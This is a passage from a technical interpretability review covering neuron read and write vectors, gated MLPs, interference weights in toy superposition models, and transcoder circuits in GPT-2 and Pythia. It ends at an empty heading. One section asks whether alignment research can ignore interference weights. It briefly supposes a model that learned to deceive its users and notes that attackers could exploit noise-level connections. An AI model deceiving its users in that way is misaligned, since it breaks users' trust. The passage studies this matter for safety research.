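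Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the last layer that works like the confidence neurons in the earlier discussion of LayerNorm. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the predictions generally became less certain. Another neuron, one layer earlier, writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886) and makes predictions more certain. Virtual weights would not reveal this relationship because it is between two write vectors, not a write vector and a read vector. The experiment did not establish that the model uses the two neurons as a general control on its confidence, and in some cases a higher activation of the first neuron made predictions more certain.

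### Neurons that erase information

A neuron that writes roughly the opposite of the direction it reads can erase what earlier layers wrote, so a later neuron may receive much less than its virtual weight implies. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some neurons do this, perhaps only under certain conditions, but they did not test the idea.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the cosine between each neuron's read and write vectors in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Almost all neurons that were active on a very large share of tokens had nearly opposite read and write vectors, and most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the model. They could not fully explain this result.

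For a stricter comparison than random directions, Oh and colleagues kept all the read and write vectors of a layer but shuffled which write vector went with which read vector. In every model they trained and tested this way, the real pairing scored higher than all 999 shuffled pairings on a measure of how closely the vectors correspond. To get the sign of each pairing, they adjusted the read vectors for normalization and the slope of the activation function on real text. In the 405-million-parameter models, 83 percent of neurons wrote against the direction they read, compared with half before training.

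To see whether training depends on these pairings, Oh and colleagues shuffled the write vectors of small models partway through training, then resumed training. The write vectors partly returned to their old directions, reaching cosines between 0.2 and 0.6 with the vectors they would have had without the shuffle. The loss recovered almost completely after all but the latest of four shuffles, so the models did not need the original pairings to perform about as well. Separately, reversing the write vectors that opposed their read vectors shifted predictions towards common tokens, so the signs matter in a trained model. Neither experiment identified a message that one neuron writes and another erases.

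Oh and colleagues compared a neuron's actual effect on the inputs of later neurons with the effect predicted from the residual path alone. Three-fifths of the predicted effect remained after four layers, and only one-fifth after twelve. By that measure, a virtual weight of 0.5 across twelve layers has, on average, the total effect of a weight of 0.1. Erasing neurons could explain much of this loss, though the measurement would also include other responses by the intermediate layers. The virtual weight still gives the direct effect correctly, but over long distances the model cancels most of that effect.

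### Gated neurons

Most current language models use gated MLPs, whose neurons have two read vectors. A neuron with gate vector $w_g$, linear input vector $w_{in}$ and write vector $w_{out}$ adds

$$\text{Swish}(w_g^\top x)\,(w_{in}^\top x)\; w_{out}$$

to the stream, where $x$ is the normalized stream vector. Some models use GELU instead of Swish. An earlier neuron therefore has two virtual weights to each gated neuron, and their effects multiply. The table shows what happens when a source adds 1 to both inputs.

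| Gate and linear input before | Activation before | Activation after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 5.7 | 11.8 | +6.1 |
| 3 and −2 | −5.7 | −3.9 | +1.8 |
| −2 and 2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| −10 and 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the third row, two positive virtual weights lower the activation, because Swish is slightly negative for moderately negative inputs.

The sign of a virtual weight is also partly arbitrary for gated neurons. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing the signs of both $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ leaves a neuron's behavior unchanged, since the two minus signs cancel. But this also reverses the sign of every virtual weight to the neuron's linear input or from its output. A negative weight from a gated neuron therefore does not necessarily mean that the neuron inhibits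 its target, because the neuron's activation may be negative too.

Gerstner and Schütze computed the cosines between the three vectors of every neuron in 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The two read vectors were usually close to perpendicular, though they may still help detect the same thing. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of 0.71 with $(1, 1)$. If both read vectors were $(1, 0)$, the neuron would have a substantial positive activation for any input with a clearly positive first coordinate. If one were $(1, 0)$ and the other $(0, 1)$, both coordinates would have to be positive, which would make the neuron more selective.

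In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons had a write vector that pointed in roughly the same or the opposite direction as one of their read vectors, with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5. In layers 7 to 11, the share reached half. More than 80 percent of these neurons had similar linear input and write vectors ($w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$) and a gate vector at a large angle to both. In all 12 models, the median cosine between $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers. Gerstner and Schütze suggested that the earlier neurons strengthen or elaborate what they detect, perhaps by adding "Dublin" when they read "Ireland", while the last layers remove information that is no longer needed for the prediction. They planned to test this by removing neurons, but the paper contains only weight measurements and case studies.

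One of their case studies shows that a neuron's weights alone can give the wrong idea of its effect. The weights of a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B suggested that it removes the prediction "again". Yet on the word "once", where "again" was a plausible continuation, the gate's input was slightly negative and the neuron strengthened "again" instead.

Oh and colleagues found the same reversal on a much larger scale in OLMo-1B, one of the 12 models. Judging by $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ alone, only one in 200 first-layer neurons appeared to write against its read vector. On real text, 199 in 200 did, because most gates there were usually closed, with inputs below zero. The weights and the behavior on real text disagreed much less in the last two layers. In the 124- and 405-million-parameter models that Oh and colleagues trained without gates, the weights gave the right sign for 96 to 99 percent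 of neurons. The early neurons that Gerstner and Schütze describe as strengthening what they read may therefore weaken it in some models, at least in the first few layers.

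## Interference between superposed features in a toy model

Suppose researchers replaced neurons with features and found every feature a model uses, each with exactly the right direction. Many virtual weights between these features would still be interference weights, because the residual stream has fewer dimensions than the model has features.

### Weight superposition

Chris Olah named this problem weight superposition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). He imagined "ideal weights" between the features of two layers, the ones a network with room for every feature would use. A real network has to squeeze them into a smaller matrix. Let $u_l$ be the direction of feature $l$ in the earlier layer, $v_k$ the direction of feature $k$ in the later one, and $W^*_{kl}$ the ideal weight between them. If each ideal weight adds its own term $W^*_{kl}\, v_k u_l^\top$ to the smaller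 matrix, the weight that a researcher reads off between features $j$ and $i$ is

$$\sum_{k,l} W^*_{kl}\,(v_i \cdot v_k)(u_l \cdot u_j).$$

For directions of length 1, the term with $k = i$ and $l = j$ is the ideal weight itself. The other terms add the other ideal weights, each scaled by how much its source overlaps with source $j$ and its target with target $i$.

Suppose a model has an ideal weight of 1 from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. If the direction for HTML code has an overlap of 0.2 with the one for France, HTML code gets a useless virtual weight of 0.2 to Paris. If a later feature for legal terms has an overlap of 0.3 with Paris, HTML code also gets a useless virtual weight of 0.06 to legal terms.

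Olah noted that one weight's leak may help by adding to another weight that the network needs, whereas interference between features always seemed harmful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) has since described helpful interference between features. If two features usually occur together, a faint trace of one whenever the other is active is often correct.

### Five features in two dimensions

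The smallest example comes from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which a network compresses a list of features $x$ into a short vector $h = Wx$ and then tries to recover the list:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

They originally asked how the network arranges its features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats the same network as a very simple circuit, in which each input feature should connect to its own output with a weight of 1 and to the other outputs with a weight of 0. The product $U = W^\top W$ contains the virtual weights, so in the intended circuit $U$ is the identity matrix.

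With five equally important features, each active 5 percent of the time, and two dimensions, the network arranges the features as a regular pentagon. Neighbors are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees. If all directions have length 1, the virtual weights are the cosines of these angles:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 \\ 0.31 & 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 \\ -0.81 & 0.31 & 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 \\ -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 & 1 & 0.31 \\ 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

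Only the five entries on the diagonal belong to the intended circuit. The other twenty are interference, and half of them are almost as large as the intended ones. The network cannot avoid interference, because the identity matrix has rank 5 and a product that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2.

The network still works fairly well because the ReLU and the bias remove much of the interference from the output. When feature 1 is active alone, the ReLU turns the two inputs of −0.81 into zero. A negative bias can remove the inputs of 0.31 as well, but it also lowers the output for feature 1, so the weights must be larger to compensate. Multiplying all the virtual weights by 1.45 and setting the bias to −0.45 reproduces a single feature with an activation of 1 exactly.

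| Active features | Intended output | Output with ReLU only | Output with ReLU, bias and larger weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Feature 1 at 0.5 | (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.15, 0, 0, 0.15) | (0.28, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Features 1 and 3 at 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0) | (0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0) |

The second row shows that the bias also shrinks weak activations. Trained networks therefore use a smaller bias, which leaves some of the noise. In the third row, features 1 and 3 are active, but the output shows feature 2 instead, because their directions add up to a vector that points exactly along feature 2. Such errors are rare because, when any feature is active, it is the only one 90 percent of the time.

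*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats only positive overlaps between features as harmful. This is accurate for inputs with one active feature, because the ReLU prevents negative overlaps from causing error. In the third row, however, the overlap of −0.81 between features 1 and 3 causes most of the error.

The ReLU and the bias remove interference from the output but don't change the virtual weights. A researcher who looked only at $U$ would see each feature strongly inhibiting two others, although the task doesn't require inhibition.

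More dimensions reduce interference, but clever arrangement helps less than one might hope. If $n$ features pass through $m$ dimensions and each keeps a weight of 1 to itself, the squares of all the entries of $U$ must add up to at least $n^2/m$. Subtracting the diagonal shows that the root mean square of the other entries is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

For the pentagon this is 0.61, exactly the value for the matrix above. When features far outnumber dimensions, the limit is about $1/\sqrt{m}$, the same as for random directions.

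### Matching the plots from a language model

Plots from a language model had made Anthropic's researchers suspect that interference weights existed. In 2023 they trained a sparse autoencoder, a wide network with only a few units active at a time, to split the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer into features. They then computed each feature's virtual weights to the logits. These connections run through the MLP's output and the residual stream, both of which have to hold the features in superposition.

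For a feature that responds to Hebrew text, the tokens with the largest weights were mostly Hebrew, while the weights of unrelated tokens formed a broad hump around zero. In two transformers trained from different random seeds, matching features both had high weights for related tokens, but their weights for unrelated tokens did not seem to agree.

Olah and colleagues wanted to see whether interference could produce such patterns in a network where they knew the right answer. They had low confidence in all their results and warned readers to treat them like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

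Their first network had 100 features in 20 dimensions, and its intended circuit was the identity. Each feature was active 2 percent of the time. If the 100 real weights equal 1, the formula above implies that the 9,900 off-diagonal weights have a root mean square of at least 0.20. Olah and colleagues stopped training early because the plots then looked more like those from the language model. They colored a histogram of the weights by how much removing each one changed the loss. The histogram resembled the one for the Hebrew feature, with a hump of interference weights and a separate group of real ones.

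They then trained the network again from a different seed. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other. With full training, the real weights matched perfectly across the two networks. The interference weights became more regular within each network but still did not match. This makes sense because the task determines the real weights, whereas the interference depends on which features happen to share dimensions.

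The comparison may work less well in language models. Researchers have to match features between the two models, and in the toy networks the features match by construction. The toy features were also independent. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations strongly influence which features a network places together, so two models trained on the same text might share some of their interference.

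Full training can also give interference weights a characteristic size. In networks with independent features that were each active a quarter of the time, the histogram had peaks at the two values from the pentagon. When each feature was active only once in a thousand inputs, the histogram had no such peaks, but the interference weights stayed below a clear upper limit.

### When real and interference weights have the same size

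In the first toy network, ignoring small weights would remove most of the interference. Some cases in the language model were harder. For example, the weights of related and unrelated tokens overlapped for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues gave the network a less trivial circuit to learn,

$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v),$$

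where $A$ is a sparse random matrix and every entry of $v$ is −0.1. The network computes

$$y' = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}} W_{\text{down}}\, x + b),$$

so its virtual weights are $U = W_{\text{up}} W_{\text{down}}$, and ideally $U$ would equal $A$. There were 128 features in 16 dimensions, and each input feature was active 30 percent of the time. The features formed eight groups of 16, with connections only inside a group. About a tenth of the possible connections in each group existed, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. That makes about 205 real weights among 16,384 entries.

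In the trained network, the real and interference weights overlapped strongly in size. Many real weights are small to begin with, and representing 128 features in 16 dimensions creates a lot of interference. Any size cutoff therefore either removes some real weights or keeps some interference.

Olah and colleagues had to search for a setup that behaved this way. In some versions, two networks trained from different seeds learned the same arrangement of features, so even their interference matched. In others, the networks made opposite all-or-nothing choices about which weights to represent. The version they chose avoided both problems, but only before training had converged. The toy model shows that the overlap is possible in a simple network, but not how common it is. The base64 feature is better evidence that the overlap occurs in practice.

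### Two definitions of interference

In the toy networks, the researchers know which weights are real because they designed the circuit. For other models they need a definition of a real weight, and Olah and colleagues proposed two.

One compares the model's weights with ideal weights. Imagine that training could set every virtual weight independently, without having to pass it through a narrow stream. The weights that minimize the loss are the ideal ones, and the interference is the difference:

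$$U_{ij} = U^{\text{ideal}}_{ij} + U^{\text{interference}}_{ij}.$$

The other definition depends on how removing a weight affects the loss. Let $\Delta L(U_{ij})$ be the increase in loss from setting $U_{ij}$ to zero. If the loss falls or stays the same, the weight is interference.

The definitions agree on the pentagon but differ elsewhere, because a weight can be part real and part interference under the first but must be entirely one or the other under the second. Suppose a connection has an ideal weight of 0.2 and an actual weight of 0.6, and only its source is active, with an activation of 1. The target receives 0.4 too much. Removing the weight would reduce the error, since the target would then receive 0.2 too little. A third of this weight is therefore real under the first definition, while all of it is interference under the second.

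Both definitions have problems. A model with freely adjustable weights might learn useful connections that the original never represented, and the first definition would count their absence from the original as interference. Training might also change what the features mean. The second definition tests one weight at a time, but weights can correct each other's errors. If a target receives 0.3 from one interference weight and −0.3 from another, removing either one alone may raise the loss, so both would look useful. Turner, Wu and Batson later used the second definition to identify interference weights in a trained transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026).

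Applying either definition to every weight in a large model would take too much computation. Olah and colleagues reported that Anthropic trained replacement layers with tens of millions of features and might eventually need billions. Ten million features have 100 trillion pairs. The first definition requires storing a weight for each pair and training all the weights on a large amount of data. The second requires a separate measurement of the loss for each pair. Researchers could still test a small sample of weights this way, to check methods that need less computation.

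### Cheaper ways to find the real weights

Olah and colleagues tried four substitutes on the toy model. In the table, $x_j$ is the source's activation, $y_i$ is the target's activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The two attribution measures come from work on language models.

| Measure | Formula | Weights it ranks highly |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | $U_{ij}$ | Large ones |
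| Expected attribution | $U_{ij}\;\mathbb{E}[x_j \text{ when } y_i > 0,\ \text{else } 0]$ | Those that contribute a lot to active targets |
| Target-weighted attribution | $U_{ij}\;\mathbb{E}[x_j y_i]\,/\,\mathbb{E}[y_i]$ | Those that contribute most when the target is strongly active |
| Coactivation frequency | Share of inputs with $x_j > 0$ and $y_i > 0$ | Those whose source and target are often active together |

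They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They first judged each measure by its recall, the share of real weights it finds, but argued that this was the wrong goal because missing a real weight that barely matters is much less serious than missing an important one. When they added up the rise in loss, $\Delta L$, over the selected weights, the results looked much more promising.

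The toy model may underestimate how well measures based on coactivation work, because its input features are independent, whereas many features in text never occur together. Olah and colleagues also trained a network with two sets of 100 features, in which an input could contain features from only one set at a time. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. Such interference does not harm the network, because its source and target are never active on the same input. For the same reason, both attribution measures and the coactivation frequency would be about zero for these weights.

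Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, trained a ranking of the weights instead of choosing a formula for it. Their method gives every weight a score. At each training step, it picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ weights with the highest scores, fades out the rest, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss. Because $k$ keeps changing, the same scores have to work for both small and large selections.

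In one test, they rebuilt the network with 128 features and 16 dimensions. To get the same patterns reliably, they had to keep $W_{\text{down}}$ at its random starting values and train only $W_{\text{up}}$ and the bias. They tried various other changes, and this one worked across different learning rates and initial weights. The need for this change is another sign that the overlap depends on details of the setup.

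They compared the four measures above with two versions of their own method and with expected gradients, which averages a weight's estimated effect over random points between its removal and its full strength. Each had 3,000 training steps with one input per step. The three added methods did far better than the original measures on both of Olah and colleagues' tests. On the test that adds up $\Delta L$, they came close to ranking the weights by their true $\Delta L$. Expected gradients was best at recovering the known connections in $A$.

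Arora and colleagues also removed many weights at once, because measuring each weight's effect separately misses how weights interact. They kept the $k$ highest-ranked weights, set the others to zero and measured the loss for different values of $k$. With the better version of their method, some of these networks had a lower loss than the network with all 16,384 virtual weights. Interference therefore measurably raises the loss in this toy model, and a researcher can remove it just by choosing which weights to keep.

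The comparison somewhat favors the method, since the last test measures nearly the same quantity that the method's training minimizes. The method also needs a score for every virtual weight, which is easy for 16,384 weights but impractical for 100 trillion. It improves on the measures that need little compute in cases where researchers can already compute the more demanding definitions.

### Recovering the ideal weights directly

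A more ambitious approach would reconstruct the ideal weights from the compressed ones. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, shows how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list of measurements. Ideal weights are presumably mostly zero too, so the same techniques might apply. But these techniques require the compression to be linear, meaning that each ideal weight adds its own fixed contribution to the small matrix. Olah assumed this in 2023, but by 2025 he and his colleagues thought it was often false.

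In the counterexample, a network must multiply each of two features by 2 but has only one dimension to hold them. It stores the features in opposite directions, as $h = x_1 - x_2$, and multiplies $h$ by 2. The two outputs are $\text{ReLU}(2h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-2h)$. If only one feature is active, the result is correct, so a single weight of 2 works for both features. Under the linear rule, the two ideal weights would each contribute 2, because the product of two negative directions is positive. The weight would then be their sum, 4, which would make both outputs twice as large as they should be. The correct weight is instead the larger of the two contributions.

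In this example, one could treat the shared weight as a single component. This is less natural when features overlap only partly, as in the network with 128 features, because each connection then needs a somewhat different value.

The objection also applies to attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into a sum of simpler components. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this method also assumes linearity but has recovered known mechanisms from toy networks with superposition. Methods that make this assumption can therefore still give useful results in some cases.

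### Whether safety research can ignore interference

Interference weights are part of the model and affect its output. Olah and colleagues still think that alignment research, which asks whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended, can probably focus on the real weights. Interference is essentially noise that remains after training because removing it would mean representing fewer features. If a model had learned to deceive its users during training, the connections responsible should be ones that lowered the loss.

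They were not fully convinced by this argument and asked for serious scrutiny of it. They thought interference probably at least matters much less than real weights. They also suggested that the answer could decide whether anyone can analyze a whole model from its weights, since an explanation that had to include all the interference might be too large to understand.

The clearest reason for doubt is adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. In a network without superposition, the weights into one output are $(1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, so an attacker can change that output only by changing the matching feature. With superposition, small changes to many features can add up. For a change to the input of fixed length, the largest possible change in the output, before the ReLU, is proportional to the length of the output's row in $U$. For evenly packed features, the row's length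 is $\sqrt{n/m}$, which is 1.6 for the pentagon and 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions. The squared error grows in proportion to $n/m$, the number of features per dimension.

Elhage and colleagues measured this effect with attacks of up to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training the networks on adversarial attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80 percent as long as the input. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to extend the conclusion to real models because other theories also explain adversarial examples.

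People try to make deployed models misbehave, and they could exploit a connection that is noise on ordinary text. Anyone studying a model's resistance to attack therefore has to keep the interference weights in the analysis.

Filtering by average loss could also remove connections that matter for alignment. Suppose two features occur together once in ten million tokens, and removing the connection between them raises the loss on that token by 1. The average loss rises by 0.0000001, a thousandth of the threshold that Olah and colleagues used for real weights. The filter would discard this connection along with the noise, even if it controlled how the model behaves in a rare and dangerous situation.

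## Feature connections through transcoders in GPT-2 and Pythia

Toy models have features that are known in advance, but researchers have to find a language model's features first, usually with sparse autoencoders. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used a related network called a transcoder. A transcoder replaces a whole MLP layer with a wider one whose units are easier to interpret, whereas an autoencoder describes a layer's activations. Transcoder features therefore have the same kind of virtual weights as neurons.

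### Why autoencoder features are not enough

Suppose one autoencoder splits the input of an MLP into features and another splits its output. Let $d$ be the direction of one input feature and $e$ the direction that reads off one output feature. A small increase in the input feature changes the output feature at the rate

$$e^\top W_O\, D(x)\, W_I\, d,$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with the slope of the activation function at each neuron. The slopes depend on the neurons' current inputs, so the rate is different on every prompt.

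Even the sign of the connection between two features can change with the input. Suppose an MLP has two ReLU neurons, the input feature raises the input of both by 1, and the output feature gives the first neuron a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1. The connection is then positive when only the first neuron is active and negative when only the second is.

| Neurons switched on | Effect of the input feature on the output feature |
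|---|---|
| First only | +1 |
| Second only | −1 |
| Both | 0 |
| Neither | 0 |

If the first two cases are equally common, the average connection is zero, even though each input feature has a strong effect whenever only one neuron is on. In GPT-2 Small, the sum is over 3,072 neurons, and a typical autoencoder feature involves many of them.

### The transcoder

A transcoder receives the same normalized input $x$ as the MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

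$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of $z(x)$ are the activations of its features. Feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and a decoder vector $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. These are its read and write weights. Dunefsky and colleagues trained the transcoder to minimize

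$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x)\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the error in the predicted output. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations, and it pushes most activations to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse copy of the MLP. The language model does not change during this training.

These equations also describe an ordinary MLP with ReLU neurons, so a transcoder differs from the layer it replaces only in width and sparsity. For GPT-2 Small, the transcoders have 24,576 features per layer, eight times the number of neurons. An autoencoder has the same form but reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder approximates the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a single ReLU for each feature. Because that ReLU is part of the feature, the only nonlinearities between one feature's output and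 the next feature's input are normalization and attention.

### Splitting an attribution in two

Put the transcoder in the place of an early MLP. It adds $\sum_j z_j(x)\, d_j$ to the residual stream, plus a constant. A feature $i$ in a later transcoder multiplies the stream by its encoder vector. Leaving out the normalization divisor, it receives

$$\sum_j z_j(x)\,\left(e_i^\top d_j\right) + e_i^\top r,$$

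where $r$ is the rest of the stream. The contribution of feature $j$ is therefore its activation times the number $e_i^\top d_j$. Dunefsky and colleagues call the activation the input-dependent factor and the product of the two vectors the input-invariant factor. The second is a virtual weight, an entry of $W_{\text{enc}} W_{\text{dec}}$ with the encoder matrix from the later layer and the decoder matrix from the earlier one.

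In an invented example, a later feature for legal citations has encoder vector $(1, 0.5)$ and a bias of −1. Three earlier features respond to years, court cases and sports scores, and their decoder vectors are $(0.3, 0.4)$, $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(-0.6, 0.4)$. Each virtual weight is the dot product of an earlier feature's decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. For the year feature, it is $1 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$.

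| Earlier feature | Virtual weight | Activation, prompt 1 | Contribution, prompt 1 | Activation, prompt 2 | Contribution, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Court case | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Sports score | −0.4 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 2.2 | | 3.7 |

Subtracting 1 for the bias gives the later feature an activation of 1.2 on the first prompt and 2.7 on the second. Someone who saw only the first prompt's contributions would think the feature was about years and miss that its strongest connection is to court cases. The weights show that connection on either prompt, but they don't show which sources are active.

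The contributions add up to the feature's input, not its activation, because the ReLU is applied afterwards. Mazur and colleagues, who applied the method to image generation, also decompose the input for this reason. Decomposing the input also lets one ask why a feature stayed off, since a negative input has contributions too.

The same split applies to a chain of features. Feature $j$ contributes $z_j\,(e_k^\top d_j)(e_i^\top d_k)$ to feature $i$ through an intermediate feature $k$ if $k$ is active, and nothing otherwise. The weights in the chain are fixed, but which intermediate features are active depends on the prompt.

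### Through attention heads and back to the tokens

Much of what a feature responds to comes from other positions. Suppose feature $j$ is active at an earlier position $s$ and an attention head moves its output to position $t$, where feature $i$ reads it. The contribution is

$$A_{ts}\; z_j(x_s)\; \left(e_i^\top W_{OV}\, d_j\right).$$

The last factor is again the same for every prompt, but the activation at $s$ and the attention from $t$ to $s$ now vary. If the fixed factor is 0.5, the activation is 4 and the head's attention from $t$ to $s$ is 0.25, the later feature receives $0.5 \times 4 \times 0.25 = 0.5$.

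The vector $W_{OV}^\top e_i$ is the direction that the later feature reads at the source position through this head. We can treat it like any other encoder vector and compute its dot products with the decoder vectors of all earlier features.

Tracing a feature's input back to the token embeddings gives what Dunefsky and colleagues call a de-embedding. Multiplying the encoder vector by the embedding matrix, $e_i^\top W_E$, gives each vocabulary token's direct effect on the feature's input. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the tokens with the highest values were pieces of surnames, especially Polish ones. The same calculation projects a neuron's read vector onto the vocabulary, but a list of tokens is more useful for a feature that responds to one thing. For a path through an attention head, $e_i^\top W_{OV} W_E$ gives each token's effect on the feature when the head attends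 to that token.

As with neurons, these lists are most informative in the first layer. In later layers, most of a feature's input may come from other features, so its de-embedding can be meaningless.

### Building a circuit

To explain one feature on one prompt, Dunefsky and colleagues search backwards from it. They compute the contributions of all earlier transcoder features at the same position, and of everything that attention heads bring in from other positions, then keep the few largest. For each of these, they repeat the calculation with that source's own encoder vector, or with the transformed vector if the source is a head. This lengthens every path by one step, and they again keep only the paths with the largest contributions. After a set number of rounds, they merge paths that share features into a single graph.

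The procedure is greedy, so it never goes back to a link it has dropped. A source that reaches the target through hundreds of small contributions will not appear in the graph, however large their sum. The graph also covers only one prompt, but its edges carry virtual weights that the researchers can look up for any other prompt. This is how they move from a single example to a hypothesis about what a feature does in general.

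### Tests on three models

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and on versions of Pythia with 410 million and 1.4 billion. They then replaced an MLP with its transcoder and measured the loss on ordinary text against the average number of active features. They repeated this for different values of $\lambda$ to plot a curve, and did the same for autoencoders. The transcoders did at least as well, which is a good result given their harder task, though the comparison covers single layers and a modest range of training settings.

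The researchers also compared the features by eye, mixing 50 random features from a transcoder on Pythia-410M with 50 from an autoencoder at the same layer. They looked at the texts that most activated each feature without knowing whether it came from the transcoder or the autoencoder.

| | Interpretable | Possibly interpretable | Not interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 41 | 8 | 1 |
| Autoencoder | 38 | 8 | 4 |

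With 50 features from each method, a difference of three could easily be chance, so the table supports only the claim that transcoder features are about as interpretable. Looking only at the strongest activations also makes both methods look better than they are, since a feature may respond to quite different things when it is weakly active.

The blind case studies test the connections more directly. Dunefsky and colleagues picked random features in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and tried to work out what each responds to from the circuit and the weights, without seeing the text of the prompts. They looked at the texts that activate each feature only at the end. In one case they correctly inferred that a feature responds to semicolons between the sources in a parenthetical citation. Of the nine studies they list, five succeeded, two mostly succeeded and two failed.

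The blind studies are some of the better evidence that feature connections carry meaning, because a researcher who reads meaning into noisy weights should guess wrong most of the time. But the blinding is imperfect, because many features in the first layer respond to particular tokens, and someone who knows which of them are active can partly reconstruct the prompt. The researchers used stricter rules in some of the studies to limit this. The true success rate is also quite uncertain, since the studies covered only nine features from one layer of one small model.

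Dunefsky and colleagues' last test used a known circuit in GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1737 to the year 17", the model favors endings above 37. Hanna and colleagues had traced this behavior in 2023 to a few attention heads and MLP layers, including MLP layer 10. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced that layer with its transcoder and studied the transcoder's most important features. They used de-embeddings through an attention head to find which starting years activate a feature, and multiplied its decoder vector by the unembedding matrix to find which endings it promotes. The important features tended to respond to starting years in some range and to promote later years.

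They also compared features with neurons by keeping only the most important units in the layer. When they kept a few dozen or fewer, the features did better than the same number of neurons at making the model prefer later years. So the transcoder gave a shorter explanation of this layer's part in the task, but it did not explain why the relevant heads attend to the starting year.

### What the fixed weights leave out

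The method always has this gap because it takes its attention patterns from a run of the original model. Dunefsky and colleagues also treat the normalization divisor as a constant, although the divisor varies between prompts.

Reconstruction error is a bigger problem, and it builds up when several layers are replaced at once. In GPT-2 Small, replacing every MLP with a transcoder raised the loss from 3.59 to 4.23. With the first and last MLPs left in place, the loss was still 4.06. By comparison, removing layer normalization from the same model raised the loss by less than 0.1. The virtual weights between features cannot describe whatever the model computes in the part that the transcoders fail to reconstruct.

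Transcoders worked less well on a specialized model. In *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Pythia-410M that predicts a cell's type from a list of its most active genes. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders raised its loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the MLPs raised it to 12.67. Of 20 random features in one layer, 7 responded to a particular gene or gene family, and most of the others responded to a fragment such as "NN" found in several gene names. For a cell from the lining of an artery, the circuit led back to three genes that biologists associate with that tissue. But it also contained many features that were hard to interpret, and the researchers picked out the gene features by hand.

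The error terms that Mazur and colleagues add keep the sum exact on a single prompt, but they have no meaning of their own and no fixed connections, so they show how much is missing without explaining it. The circuits were still good enough to guide changes to the model. To make an image model draw an object in an unusual color, the researchers adjusted features from the circuit. This worked more often than adjusting the target feature alone, and ruined the object less often than adjusting features that were merely active at the same time.

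With 24,576 features per layer, each pair of layers in GPT-2 Small has about 604 million virtual weights, and the stream they pass through is no wider than before. Many are interference weights. In one of the researchers' examples, two features in the first layer had by far the largest virtual weights to a feature in layer 6, but three other first-layer features contributed most to it on the prompt they examined. Some large weights may connect features that never occur together, as they did in the toy network with two separate sets of features. Multiplying by the activations removes such weights from the description, but makes it specific to a prompt again.

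Dunefsky tried to deal with this during training by penalizing the connections from transcoder features to the features of an autoencoder. The transcoder features were often polysemantic and the connections looked strange, so he set the idea aside. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes a later attempt that trains a small, fixed set of connections for each feature, so that two features are either always connected or never. The connections were often interpretable, but this model also uses the original model's attention patterns.

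### Skip transcoders

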